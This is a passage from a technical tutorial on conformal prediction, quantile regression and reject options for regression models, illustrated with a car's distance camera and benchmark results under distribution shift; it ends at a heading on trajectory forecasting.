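Raising q helps while F is smaller than p and hurts once F is larger, so the loss is lowest where F equals p.

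Suppose ten distances are equally likely for a blurry frame: 31, 35, 38, 39, 40, 41, 42, 43, 44 and 47 metres. At the 25% level, the best output should be 38 metres, with two distances below it and seven above.

| Output q (m) | Average pinball loss, p = 0.25 |
|---|---|
| 35 | 1.65 |
| 38 | 1.50 |
| 39 | 1.55 |
| 40 | 1.70 |

Squared error would instead give the mean, 40 metres.

### Errors that lean to one side

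Variance does not indicate whether large deviations fall above or below the mean. Consider two blurry frames, each showing a vehicle ahead. In the first, the vehicle has a 90% chance of being an ordinary car at 41 metres and a 10% chance of being a tiny car at 31 metres. In the second, it has a 90% chance of being an ordinary car at 39 metres and a 10% chance of being a van at 49 metres. Both distance distributions have a mean of 40 metres and a variance of 0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 9² = 9.

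| Frame | Variance (m²) | 5% quantile (m) | 95% quantile (m) | Overestimates above 4.7 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible tiny car | 9 | 31 | 41 | 10% |
| Possible van | 9 | 39 | 49 | 0% |

A threshold on the variance accepts or rejects both frames together, but the 5% quantile separates them. Only the frame with the possible tiny car is dangerous for a vehicle that relies on an estimate of 40 metres.

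Estimated quantiles, like estimated variances, can be wrong. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, trained networks to output 5% and 95% quantiles on 11 datasets, and the intervals contained 88.5% of the true values on average instead of 90%. They also cite a study in which the share of true values inside such networks' intervals ranged from the intended 95% to well below 50%, depending on the training settings.

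### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the width of intervals from errors on held-out data. The split version adds almost no computation, because it trains the model only once, as *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) points out. For the distance camera it has four steps:

1. Train the network on one part of the labelled frames and freeze it.
2. Run it on the remaining n frames, the calibration set, and record the absolute errors.
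3. Choose the interval coverage 1 − α, multiply it by n + 1 and round up. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at that position. Call it Q.
4. For each new frame, output the interval from f(x) − Q to f(x) + Q.

Suppose the ten invented frames A to J form the calibration set. Their sorted errors are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 4.0 and 8.0 metres. For an interval coverage of 80%, the position is 0.8 × 11 = 8.8, rounded up to 9, so Q is the ninth error, 4 metres. A prediction of 30 metres gets the interval from 26 to 34 metres. For 90%, the position is 10 and Q is 8 metres. For 95%, the position is 11, but there are only ten errors, so the interval is infinitely wide. A target of 95% needs at least 19 calibration frames.

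The method uses n + 1 because the new frame's error is counted along with the ten calibration errors. If the new frame comes from the same source as the other ten, its error is equally likely to take any of the 11 places in the ranking. The probability that it takes one of the first nine places, and so is no larger than the ninth calibration error, is 9/11, or 81.8%.

The method assumes only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration frames and the new frame is equally likely. The interval then contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α. This holds for any data distribution and any model, since a poor network gets wider intervals. If no two errors are equal, the probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), which is 89% in the example.

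The probability is an average over calibration sets and over new frames. With ten calibration frames, the interval coverage from one particular set typically differs from 81.8% by about 11 percentage points. With 1,000 frames, the typical difference is about one point. More calibration data does not remove the averaging over new frames, so the intervals can still contain the true distance far less often in fog than on clear roads. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can guarantee the same interval coverage at every input without assumptions about the data.

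### One width for every input

In the example, every interval is 8 metres wide. That is far too wide for frame C, where the car ahead is 10 metres away and the error was 0.3 metres, and too narrow for frame J, where the car is 78 metres away. The width also can't be used for a reject option, because any limit on it would accept every frame or none.

The simplest remedy is to divide each calibration error by the frame's error score before sorting. For the ten frames, the ninth smallest ratio is 1.23, from frame J. Each interval is the prediction plus or minus 1.23 times the score, so frame A gets 12.2 ± 0.4 metres and frame J gets 70 ± 8 metres. The widths vary, but they rank the frames in the same order as the scores because every score is multiplied by the same number.

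Romano and colleagues argue that this remedy has another weakness. The score usually comes from a model fitted to training errors, so the interval widths hardly adapt if the network has nearly memorised its training data.

### Conformalised quantile regression

Their alternative starts from a model that outputs a lower quantile L(x) and an upper quantile U(x), trained with the pinball loss. For each calibration frame, it then computes how far the true value lies outside the interval:

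E = max(L(x) − y, y − U(x)).

If the interval runs from 36 to 44 metres, a true distance of 45 gives E = 1. A true distance of 40 gives E = −4, because it lies 4 metres inside the nearer end. Q is the value of E at the same position in the sorted list as before, and the final interval runs from L(x) − Q to U(x) + Q. With Q = 0.5, the example interval becomes 35.5 to 44.5 metres. If the model's intervals are too wide, Q is negative and the correction shrinks them. The guarantee is the same as for the plain method.

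Romano and colleagues compared the methods at a target coverage of 90%, using 20 random splits of each dataset. The table gives the averages for neural networks, with interval widths measured relative to the average size of the target variable.

| Method | Average width | Interval coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal, one width | 2.16 | 89.92% |
| Split conformal, scaled by predicted error | 1.81 | 89.95% |
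| Quantile network without correction | 1.49 | 88.51% |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 1.40 | 90.05% |

The corrected intervals were narrower than the uncorrected ones even though the method set aside half of the training data for calibration. One likely reason is that Romano and colleagues tuned the quantile levels inside the method by cross-validation, which does not affect the guarantee. Conformalised quantile regression beat both other conformal methods on 10 of the 11 datasets.

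A variant corrects the two ends of the interval separately, so each has its own guarantee. This raised the average width from 1.40 to 1.58. It is still the better choice for the braking car, because only the lower end matters there.

### Turning an interval into a rejection

Intervals alone don't solve the user's problem. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) notes that guaranteed interval coverage is of limited use when the intervals are too wide to inform a decision, and that the system then needs a reject option. The most common rule uses the width as the error score, as Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) do in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, and withholds the prediction when

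U(x) − L(x) > limit.

With a tolerance t, a more direct rule withholds the prediction when any value in the interval would make it a failure:

f(x) − L(x) > t or U(x) − f(x) > t.

If only overestimates count as failures, the second condition no longer applies, and the braking car withholds its distance prediction when f(x) − L(x) is more than 4.7 metres. The next table compares this rule with a 9.4-metre limit on interval width, which is the width of a symmetric interval that reaches 4.7 metres either side of the prediction.

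| Frame | Prediction (m) | Interval (m) | Width limit of 9.4 m | One-sided tolerance of 4.7 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 24 | 23 to 26 | accept | accept |
| Possible tiny car | 40 | 31 to 41 | reject | reject |
| Possible van | 40 | 39 to 49 | reject | accept |
| Partly hidden car | 50 | 44 to 51 | accept | reject |

The width limit withholds a harmless prediction for the van and lets through a 6-metre overestimate for the partly hidden car.

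The one-sided rule also keeps part of the conformal guarantee. The system accepts a prediction only when L(x) is at least f(x) − 4.7, so if an accepted prediction is more than 4.7 metres too high, the true distance is below L(x). If the lower end has a 95% guarantee, this happens on at most 5% of all frames. The share among accepted frames can be higher, because a guarantee over all inputs may not hold for selected ones, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. A rate of 5% would be far too high for emergency braking, and a target of 0.1% requires at least 999 calibration frames.

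Often the car doesn't need to reject. With a braking threshold of 48 metres, an interval from 55 to 85 metres is wide, but every distance in it leads to the same decision. An interval from 45 to 51 metres is narrow but contains the threshold, so the decision is uncertain. The car could then brake as a precaution.

### What width detects and what it misses

Rubi and Katz tested the width of 95% intervals as an error score on 18 tabular datasets. It was good at picking out inputs where the interval held the true value but the point prediction was far off, with an AUROC of 0.72. For inputs where the interval missed the true value, the AUROC was 0.38, which is worse than chance. Their point prediction always lies inside the interval, so its error can't exceed the width when the interval holds the true value. Narrow intervals miss more often than wide ones, so inputs where the interval misses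 tend to get lower error scores.

Their jointly trained gate gave a lower selective risk than interval width on all 20 datasets, including two sets of images, and closed a median of 59% of the gap between width and the oracle. It helped little where the spread of errors was about the same for all inputs. It also requires training a new model for each answer rate, whereas a limit on width can be changed at any time without retraining. Width beat disagreement among five networks on 18 of the 20 datasets, so it is a reasonable default when the aim is to avoid large point errors.

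### Conformalized selective regression

In *Conformalized Selective Regression*, Sokol, Moniz and Chawla (2024) built a reject option from conformalised quantile regression. They trained the quantile models on 70% of the data, calibrated them on 10% for 95% interval coverage, and rejected test inputs whose corrected interval was wider than a threshold. They argue that conformal prediction accounts for the biases of the particular model, which conditional variance ignores.

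The experiments used four datasets, on reoffending, crime in US communities, medical costs and law students. The baselines were the fairness method of Shah and colleagues and the plug-in method of Denis and colleagues, with a variance estimated from ten nearest neighbours. All the methods used the same predictions and differed only in which ones they withheld. The table gives the area under the curve of error against answer rate, where lower is better.

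| Dataset | Interval width | Shah and colleagues | Denis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities | 0.328 | 0.505 | 0.381 |
| Reoffending | 0.705 | 0.800 | 0.846 |
| Medical costs | 0.484 | 0.655 | 0.588 |
| Law students | 0.838 | 0.897 | 0.877 |

Interval width ranked first on 20 of 25 further datasets, the plug-in method on three and the fairness method on two. At answer rates of 80% to 95%, the results depended more on the kind of model. In a table from Sokol and colleagues, interval width had the lowest error in 15 of 16 comparisons with random forests and 14 of 16 with quantile neural networks, but only 8 of 16 with boosted trees.

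The conformal step can't explain these wins. The corrected width is

U(x) − L(x) + 2Q,

and Q is the same for every input. At any given answer rate, the system withholds exactly the predictions that it would withhold using the uncorrected widths, so all the ranking comes from the quantile models. The correction matters only when the user sets the width limit in real units, such as metres. The baselines were also fairly weak. The method of Shah and colleagues aims to protect subgroups, and Denis and colleagues had themselves found that the choice of variance model matters a lot. The results therefore show that quantile widths can beat a simple variance estimate, but not that they beat a good one.

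Sokol and colleagues also propose choosing the answer rate at which the system comes closest to zero error and a 100% answer rate. With errors scaled so that the worst is 1, the distance is √(error² + (1 − answer rate)²). An error of 0.50 at an answer rate of 80% and an error of 0.45 at 70% give almost the same distance, 0.54. The formula fixes the trade-off between errors and rejections without considering how much a rejection harms the user.

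### Rejecting on a whole distribution

Two quantiles describe the ends of a distribution. Dombry and Zaoui (2025), in *Distributional regression with reject option*, let the model output all of it, as a function H(u) that gives the probability that the true value is at most u. They measure the error with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS(H, y) = ∫ (H(u) − 1[y ≤ u])² du,

where 1[y ≤ u] is 1 if y is at most u and 0 otherwise. The result is in the unit of the target, here metres. If the model puts all the probability on one value, the CRPS is the absolute error. It also equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels.

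If K is the true distribution at an input, the average CRPS splits into two parts:

∫ K(u)(1 − K(u)) du + ∫ (H(u) − K(u))² du.

The first part, called the entropy, depends only on the data, like the conditional variance. The second corresponds to the squared bias and is zero when the model outputs the true distribution. So, as with squared error, the best rule for a rejection cost λ is to output K when its entropy is at most λ and reject otherwise. If the share of rejections is fixed instead, the threshold is a percentile of the entropy.

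In practice, Dombry and Zaoui compute the entropy from the model's own distribution and set the threshold on unlabelled data. They tested a random forest and nearest neighbours on the toxicity, airfoil and concrete datasets, with 100 random splits each. The average rejection rates were within one percentage point of the requested rates. Rejecting half of the inputs lowered the average CRPS by 26% to 29% for the forest and by 19% to 21% for nearest neighbours. The choice of model mattered more than the reject option. On the airfoil and concrete data, the forest had a lower average CRPS with no rejections than nearest neighbours had after rejecting 90% of inputs. Dombry and Zaoui did not compare entropy with variance or interval width as a score.

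Entropy ranks inputs differently from variance. For the possible tiny car, K(u) is 0.1 between 31 and 41 metres, so the entropy is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 metres. The possible van also has an entropy of 0.9 metres. A normal distribution with the same variance of 9 has a higher entropy, 1.69 metres, because entropy gives less weight than variance to rare large errors. An entropy limit of 1 metre would therefore accept the possible tiny car and reject the normal case. However, a prediction of 40 metres is more than 4.7 metres too high 10% of the time for the possible tiny car, and only about 6% of the time in the normal case.

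For the braking car, the engineer can still use the full distribution to find the probability of a dangerous overestimate, meaning that the true distance is below f(x) − 4.7. The engineer can read this probability off as H(f(x) − 4.7) and compare it directly with a limit.

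## Guarantees for accepted predictions and where they break

Conformal prediction guarantees that a chosen share of all intervals, say 90%, contain the true value. A system with a reject option shows its users only some of those intervals, and the share of these that contain the true value can be well below 90%.

### Interval coverage among accepted predictions

Suppose the distance camera outputs 90% intervals for 10,000 frames and withholds its prediction when the interval is wide.

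| Frames | Number | Intervals that miss the true distance | Interval coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow interval, accepted | 6,000 | 900 | 85% |
| Wide interval, withheld | 4,000 | 100 | 97.5% |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 | 90% |

The guarantee holds, because 9,000 of the 10,000 intervals contain the true distance. But the car uses only the 6,000 narrow ones, and 15% of those miss.

Selecting by width naturally causes this because estimated widths contain mistakes. If the network underestimates the spread for some frame, its interval is too narrow, and a limit on width is more likely to accept it. Rubi and Katz saw the same tendency on tabular data, where narrow intervals missed more often than wide ones. Selection can also raise coverage. Intervals of one fixed width are far too wide for nearby cars, so a system that accepted only nearby cars would have interval coverage above 90%.

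The damage has a limit. At worst, every miss falls on an accepted frame, so

misses among accepted predictions ≤ misses among all predictions ÷ answer rate.

If 10% of all intervals miss, at most 16.7% of the accepted intervals miss at an answer rate of 60%. The limit is 10.5% at an answer rate of 95% and 50% at 20%. For the braking car with a 95% guarantee on the lower end of its interval, up to 8.3% of accepted predictions could be dangerous overestimates at an answer rate of 60%. An engineer who needs at most 10% misses among accepted frames at that answer rate could ask for 94% interval coverage over all frames. This is safe but usually makes the intervals wider than necessary, because it assumes that no withheld interval would have missed.

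### Calibrating on the accepted cases only

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* describes a more precise remedy, computing the interval correction from the accepted calibration examples alone. If the camera's rule accepts 600 of 1,000 calibration frames, the engineer sorts only the errors of those 600. In the example, the correction grows until 90% of the accepted intervals contain the true distance. The acceptance rule has to use the uncorrected width, because otherwise a larger correction would change which frames it accepts.

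The remedy works only if the rule treats the new frame exactly as it treats the calibration frames. A width limit fixed in advance does this, but one computed from the calibration frames does not quite. Suppose the engineer sets the limit at the eighth smallest of ten calibration scores. One of the eight accepted calibration frames is then exactly at the limit, while an accepted new frame always scores below it. The new frame can never have the highest score of the nine, so the nine are not exchangeable, which the conformal argument requires them to be.

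A valid guarantee for accepted predictions can still average over very different situations. Suppose the camera accepts 95 of 100 frames in sunshine and 5 of 100 in heavy rain. The basic guarantee averages over all accepted frames, so the sunny ones dominate it. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) defines stricter versions that must hold separately for each number, or each exact set, of accepted inputs. A guarantee for each number would apply separately to batches with only five accepted frames.

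### Choosing a threshold with a bounded failure rate

Many systems output a single number without an interval. Their users need a limit on how often accepted predictions fail. Measuring the failure rate on held-out data isn't enough, because a small sample can contain few failures by luck.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, solved this problem for classifiers that are already trained. Applied to the distance camera, their method has four steps:

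1. Run the network on m held-out frames with known distances, and sort the frames by error score.
2. Try a threshold in the middle. Count the accepted frames, n, and the failures among them, k.
3. Compute an upper bound b on the failure rate, using the formula below.
4. If b is below the target, try a looser threshold, and otherwise a stricter one. Halve the remaining range each time.

The bound is the value of b that solves

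Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ.

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the true failure rate is b. With δ = 5%, b is the rate at which that probability is 5%. In the earlier example with 50 failures among 9,000 accepted predictions, the measured rate is 0.56% and the 95% upper bound is about 0.70%.

The more thresholds are tried, the more likely one of them is to have a low count by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore divide δ by the number of thresholds tried, which is log₂ m rounded up. The bound is valid for any error score, but with a poor score the system withholds more predictions or ends up with a bound above the target.

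One test of the method used photographs in ten categories and a network that was wrong on about 6.5% of them. About 5,000 images were used to set the threshold and another 5,000 to check it. With a target error of 1%, the system answered on 78.6% of the check images and was wrong on 0.92% of those. With a target of 2%, it answered on 84.7% and was wrong on 1.49% of those.

The reported bounds look too low, however. For the 1% target, the threshold accepted about 3,911 of the first 5,000 images, with 31 errors. The paper gives a bound of 0.99% at 99.9% confidence, but its own formula gives about 1.3% for those counts, and about 1.5% after δ is divided among 13 thresholds. A bound of 0.99% corresponds to roughly 88% confidence. The method is sound, but this result is weaker evidence for it than the published figures suggest.

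*Risk-Controlled Selective Prediction for Regression Deep Neural Network Models* (Jiang, Zhao and Wang, 2020) addresses risk control for regression networks. If a prediction counts as a failure when its error exceeds a set tolerance, the method used for classifiers needs no change, because its formula uses only the number of failures.

### How many cases a low failure rate takes

If none of the n accepted cases is a failure, only one term of the sum remains, and the formula becomes

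(1 − b)ⁿ = δ.

For δ = 5% and a small b, this gives b ≈ 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. An engineer who wants to show that at most 1 in 1,000 accepted predictions fails therefore needs about 3,000 accepted cases without a single failure. Each failure raises the number:

| Failures among accepted cases | 95% upper bound | Cases needed to show 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ n | about 3,000 |
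| 1 | 4.7 ÷ n | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ n | about 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5 ÷ n | about 10,500 |

The table counts accepted cases, so at an answer rate of 60%, finding 3,000 of them takes 5,000 labelled frames. It also assumes that the engineer fixed the threshold before looking at the data. If the engineer instead searches for the threshold on 8,000 held-out frames, the method tries 13 thresholds and allots each a thirteenth of the 5% chance that the bound fails. This raises the number of failure-free cases needed from 3,000 to about 5,600. Choosing the threshold on one set of frames and computing the bound once on another can take fewer labelled frames.

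The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. A camera recording at 30 frames per second captures 3,000 frames in 100 seconds, but those frames may all show one car on one road, in which case they provide almost no evidence about the failure rate elsewhere.

*Learn then Test* (2021) uses the same binomial calculation to get a p-value for each candidate threshold. Its example is an image classifier with an error limit of 15% among accepted images, at 90% confidence.

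*LEC* (2025) replaces the binomial formula with simple counting. It looks for the loosest threshold at which

failures − α × accepted cases < −1,

where α is the target failure rate. With a target of 1% and 600 accepted cases, this allows at most four failures. With a target of 1 in 1,000 and no failures, 1,001 cases are enough, a third of the number above. The rule needs fewer cases because it controls the failure rate on average over possible calibration sets, which is a weaker promise than 95% confidence in the one set the engineer has. A system that really fails once in 500 cases gets through 1,001 of them without a failure about 13% of the time.

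The failure rate among accepted cases can also rise when the threshold gets stricter, as the selective risk did for the ten invented frames. Standard conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction from intervals that miss the true value to other losses, requires a loss that never rises as the threshold moves in the safe direction. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) avoids this requirement for classifiers by measuring stability, which is how little the chosen threshold depends on any single calibration example, and uses it to derive a bound on the accuracy of accepted predictions.

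### Why squared error resists such bounds

All of these calculations count failures, and each failure adds 1 to the count however large the error, whereas squared error has no such limit.

Suppose the squared error on accepted frames averages 1 square metre, except that once in 10,000 frames the network outputs the distance to a far-off object instead of the car ahead and is off by 200 metres. Those frames add 40,000 ÷ 10,000 = 4 square metres to the average, so the true selective risk is 5. A sample of 3,000 accepted frames has a 74% chance of containing no such frame, and its measured risk is then about 1. A larger rare error would raise the true risk without changing the measured risk of that sample. Bounding the true risk from a sample of any size therefore requires some assumption about how large the errors can get.

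A physical limit on the error may still give only a loose guarantee. If both the true distance and the estimate always lie between 0 and 200 metres, the squared error can't exceed 40,000 square metres. But 3,000 frames without an error that large only rule out rates above 0.1%, and errors at that rate could add 40 square metres to the selective risk. The engineer can then guarantee only that the selective risk is below about 41 square metres, although the measured risk was 1.

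If a failure is any error larger than a tolerance, the same rare event adds only 0.01 percentage points to the failure rate. Capping the squared error, for example at 25 square metres, keeps some information about error size. Errors too rare to appear in 3,000 frames then add at most 0.025 square metres to the average. With this cap, a 50-metre miss counts the same as a 5-metre one.

Methods for "general" losses still need an upper limit on the loss. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) bounds the average loss of the accepted predictions in a batch. One step of the proof replaces the average loss during an unlikely event with the event's probability, which works only if the average loss can't exceed 1.

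### Selective conformal risk control

*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2025) controls both the answer rate and the loss on accepted inputs. The system first decides whether to accept an input and, if it does, outputs a set of possible answers. The user chooses a minimum answer rate and a maximum average loss. The loss must lie between 0 and 1 and must never rise when the set gets larger. The paper gives two algorithms that handle the acceptance threshold differently.

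SCRC-T recomputes that threshold for every new input, using the scores of the calibration examples and the new input together. This treats every example the same way, so the accepted ones remain exchangeable. The algorithm then makes the sets just large enough that the total loss on the m accepted calibration examples is at most (m + 1)α − 1, where α is the maximum average loss. With 699 accepted examples and a maximum of 10%, the total can be at most 69. Even if the new input has the worst possible loss of 1, the average over all 700 is then at most 10%. This guarantee holds exactly for any sample size, but only on average over calibration sets and new inputs.

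SCRC-I computes the threshold once, from the calibration examples, and reuses it. Accepted examples are then not quite exchangeable with an accepted new input, so the algorithm works with all the examples and gives withheld ones a loss of zero. It limits the average of this loss to α times the answer rate. Dividing by the answer rate then gives a limit of α for the accepted inputs, by the same reasoning as in the 60% example. The true answer rate is unknown, so the algorithm uses a cautious lower estimate,

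measured answer rate − √(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2n),

where n is the number of calibration examples. With 999 examples, of which it accepts 699, and δ = 5%, the lower estimate is 65.7% instead of 70%, and the total loss can be only about 65. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set.

Two details weaken the exact guarantee. First, the published formula rounds (m + 1)α up when it isn't a whole number. With 700 accepted examples and a 10% target, it allows a total loss of 70, which gives a bound of 71 ÷ 701, or 10.1%. Second, the full version of the algorithm also tries looser thresholds and keeps the one that gives the smallest sets. That choice depends on the calibration labels, but the theorem requires a threshold that is fixed in advance or chosen in a way that treats all the examples alike.

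Xu and colleagues tested both algorithms only on classification, using photographs in ten categories and retina images that doctors had graded from 0 to 4 for damage from diabetes. Both algorithms met their targets, averaged over 100 repetitions. With a maximum loss of 10% and an answer rate of 70%, SCRC-I had an average loss of about 9.6% on the photographs and 9.4% on the retina images. SCRC-T performed almost identically and produced slightly smaller sets, but it needed much more computation.

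They leave regression to future work. The theory should extend to prediction intervals, because a loss of 1 whenever the interval misses the true value meets both conditions, and widening an interval never makes it miss more often. The theory does not extend to the squared error of a point prediction.

### Image data that differ from the calibration data

Every guarantee so far requires new inputs to resemble the calibration data. Gustafsson and colleagues tested what happens when they don't, using eight image datasets in which a network has to predict one number from each image. Six of the datasets were real, four of them medical, and two were computer-generated. Variants of the computer-generated ones brought the total to 12.

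The researchers compared ten methods, all based on the same type of network. Five gave an interval for every image, using plain conformal prediction, a variance head, quantile regression and two kinds of ensemble. The other five added a reject option. They calibrated every method to 90% interval coverage on held-out images that resembled the training data, then measured coverage on test images.

On the two datasets without a shift, all the methods had interval coverage very close to 90%. In one shifted variant, the networks were trained to count cells in images with 51 to 150 cells and tested on images with 1 to 200. Coverage fell to between 50% and 59% for the five methods that made a prediction for every input. None of these methods reached 90% on any of the real datasets. Coverage for plain conformal prediction, which has a formal guarantee, fell to 60% when predicting the volume of a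 heart chamber.

The reject option that was most successful at catching the bad cases fitted a simple density model to the network's internal features on the training images, and withheld predictions for new images whose features were too unusual. The threshold accepted 95% of the calibration images. The table shows the results for a network with a variance head.

| Prediction task | Test images compared with training images | Interval coverage, all images | Answer rate | Interval coverage, accepted images |
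|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells (generated) | same kind | 90% | 95% | 91% |
| Cells (generated) | counts outside the training range | 54% | 54% | 89% |
| Cells (generated) | counts from a gap in the training range | 66% | 49% | 89% |
| Brain tumour size | different scans, same source | 87% | 97% | 88% |
| Regional wealth from satellites | other African countries | 84% | 94% | 85% |
| Skin lesion size | Australia instead of Austria | 80% | 85% | 82% |
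| Heart chamber volume | full instead of contracted heart | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| Building area from the air | rural Austria instead of US cities | 70% | 65% | 77% |
| Area of cell nuclei | other hospitals | 59% | 91% | 60% |

On the generated images, the reject option worked almost perfectly, but it withheld about half of the predictions. On the real images, it hardly helped. For the heart volumes, for example, it withheld 29% of the predictions and raised interval coverage by only two percentage points. Gustafsson and colleagues don't know why the results differ so much between the two kinds of data. They suggest that real images may need a better way to detect unusual inputs than a simple density model over features.

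The answer rate does not reliably reveal a shift in the data. It should stay near 95% when nothing has changed, and it fell to about 50% on the shifted cell images. But it fell only to 91% on the cell nuclei, even though four in ten intervals there missed the true value.

Predicted variance was a worse score. For cell counts from a gap in the training range, selecting by variance accepted 97% of the images, and interval coverage stayed at 65%. Jordahn and colleagues had described this weakness for inputs that lie between groups of training examples. Rejection sometimes appeared to lower coverage. When an ensemble withheld heart-volume predictions on which its members disagreed, it answered on 69% of the images and interval coverage fell from 80% to 76%, though results varied by two or three points between runs.

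Gustafsson and colleagues warn that formal guarantees can create a false sense of security in such conditions. They used one network design and images of only 64 by 64 pixels, so the exact percentages may not transfer to larger models. The conformal guarantee failed because its central assumption was false, which doesn't depend on the network.

### Engineering data beyond the training range

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, by Lawal and colleagues, repeats this kind of test on seven tables of engineering data. It compares 12 methods with a target interval coverage of 95%, at three levels of difficulty:

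- **Random split:** the test data resemble the training data.
- **Soft shift:** the test data lean towards one end of some physical variable, such as temperature, but overlap with the training data.
- **Hard shift:** the training data contain little or nothing like the test data.

For five datasets, the hard shift means extrapolation. For example, the models learn the strength of concrete up to 28 days old and predict it for older concrete, or learn a power plant's output in cool weather and predict it for the hottest hours. For the other two, the conditions change in a way that the inputs may not show. In one, the models predict the remaining life of jet engines with a new type of fault, and in the other, they use a cheap air-quality sensor, set up before December, through the winter.

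The table gives average interval coverage for some of the methods. The last column gives the average interval width as a share of the target variable's range.

| Method | Random split | Soft shift | Hard shift | Width under hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% | 67% |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% | 56% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 96% | 91% | 60% | 41% |
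| Conformalised quantile regression | 96% | 91% | 56% | 31% |
| Split conformal, one width | 96% | 89% | 48% | 22% |
| Boosted trees with predicted variance | 88% | 81% | 40% | 15% |

Under hard shift, interval coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for all 11 methods that always gave an interval. Under soft shift, split conformal prediction had 89% coverage overall but 79% in its worst subgroup, which on several datasets was the one furthest from the training data.

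The methods failed in different ways. Models based on decision trees predict a constant beyond the edge of their training data. When Lawal and colleagues trained such models on buildings with windows up to 25% of the floor area and tested them at 40%, the models repeated the heating load they had learned at 25%, and at most 4% of their intervals contained the true value. Conformal correction couldn't help, because it set the amount of widening using data where the predictions were good. A Gaussian process is a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, so its intervals do widen. But on one dataset, the intervals that contained every true value were twice as wide as the target's entire range.

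The ensemble's intervals were much too narrow, but they tended to be wider where the errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65. Withholding a fixed share of its predictions, those with the widest intervals, could therefore still lower the average error under hard shift. If an engineer instead set a limit on interval width in real units, the accepted predictions would include far larger errors than intended.

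Tuning the models on the original data didn't reliably improve their intervals under hard shift either. Settings that improved the intervals on the original data also tended to improve them under soft shift, but the size of the improvement on the original data had almost no correlation (0.04) with the improvement under hard shift.

### A method that mostly declined to answer

The twelfth method, weighted conformalised quantile regression, can withhold predictions. It gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs, using a classifier trained to tell a batch of new inputs, without their true values, from the old ones. Each new input also has a weight. When that weight exceeds 5% of the total, the method's 95% interval becomes infinitely wide, which Lawal and colleagues count as withholding the prediction. With equal weights, this is the familiar rule that a finite 95%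 interval needs at least 19 calibration examples.

Under hard shift, the method withheld 85% of its predictions on average, and 98% on the five extrapolation datasets.

| Dataset | Withheld under hard shift | Interval coverage on answered cases |
|---|---|---|
| Building heating, yacht resistance, ship turbine | 100% | none answered |
| Concrete strength | 97% | 67% |
| Power plant output | 95% | 93% |
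| Air-quality sensor | 68% | 95% |
| Jet engine life | 37% | 97% |

The system's interval coverage stayed near its 95% target on three of the four datasets where it answered at all. On the concrete dataset, it answered only about eight cases per run, and a third of those intervals missed the true value. That is too few cases to measure coverage well, but the result shows that a system can decline to answer nearly every case and still miss its target on the cases it does answer.

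Withholding predictions is the right response to extrapolation, because the calibration data contain no information about errors in the new region. The method happened to do well on the sensor and the engines, but it had no guarantee there. Their inputs still resemble the calibration inputs, but the relation between input and true value has changed, and no weighting of the inputs can correct for that.

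It also withheld many predictions under soft shift, where a valid answer exists in principle: 26% for the concrete, 54% for the buildings and 76% for the yachts. Unequal weights leave few calibration examples that count. If 99 examples have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is

(sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights) = 199² ÷ 10,099 ≈ 4.

Lawal and colleagues tested whether errors in the estimated weights were causing the method to withhold predictions. They used the exact weights on six datasets, where they knew them because they had constructed the shift themselves. The method then withheld slightly more predictions, 28% instead of 26%. The limiting factor was the number of useful calibration examples, so collecting more in the region where they are sparse should help.

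### Repeated measurements and checks after deployment

A guarantee can also fail without any shift if the calibration set contains many measurements of the same object. The jet engine data have one row for each flight of each engine. Lawal and colleagues compared setting aside calibration data by whole engines with setting it aside by random rows. The interval coverage of split conformal prediction on new engines was 96% with whole engines and 90% with random rows. In the worst band of remaining life, it was 90% with whole engines and 78% with random rows. The random-row intervals looked better because they were about a quarter narrower, but the model had been trained on other flights of the calibration engines, so its errors on them were smaller than on new engines. For the distance camera, the equivalent of splitting by engine is splitting by drive instead of by frame.

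After deployment, only true values can reveal a change that the inputs don't show. In one run on the air-quality data, interval coverage from December to March was 86% to 93% a month for conformalised quantile regression and 69% to 74% for the Gaussian process, compared with 93% to 97% before December. The drop came with the season, so tests from the autumn did not reveal it. Across all the methods and datasets, interval coverage fell most where the prediction error had grown most, with a rank correlation of 0.74. A few measurements with a reference instrument can therefore provide an early sign that coverage is falling.

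By the binomial formula, an engineer needs 59 accepted winter cases without a failure to show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of accepted predictions fail in winter. These cases have to come from many separate days, because 59 consecutive hours may share the same weather and traffic.

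## Trajectories and other multi-part outputs

A trajectory forecaster that predicts a car's position five times a second for the next five seconds outputs 25 positions. Most forecasters also output several alternative paths, each with a probability. A reject option can then withhold only part of this output, such as everything after the first two seconds of a path.

Errors usually grow with the horizon, which is how far ahead the forecast is. If a forecaster doesn't account for a car braking at 2 m/s², the forecast position is 1 metre off after one second, 9 metres after three and 25 metres after five.

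### Measures of path error

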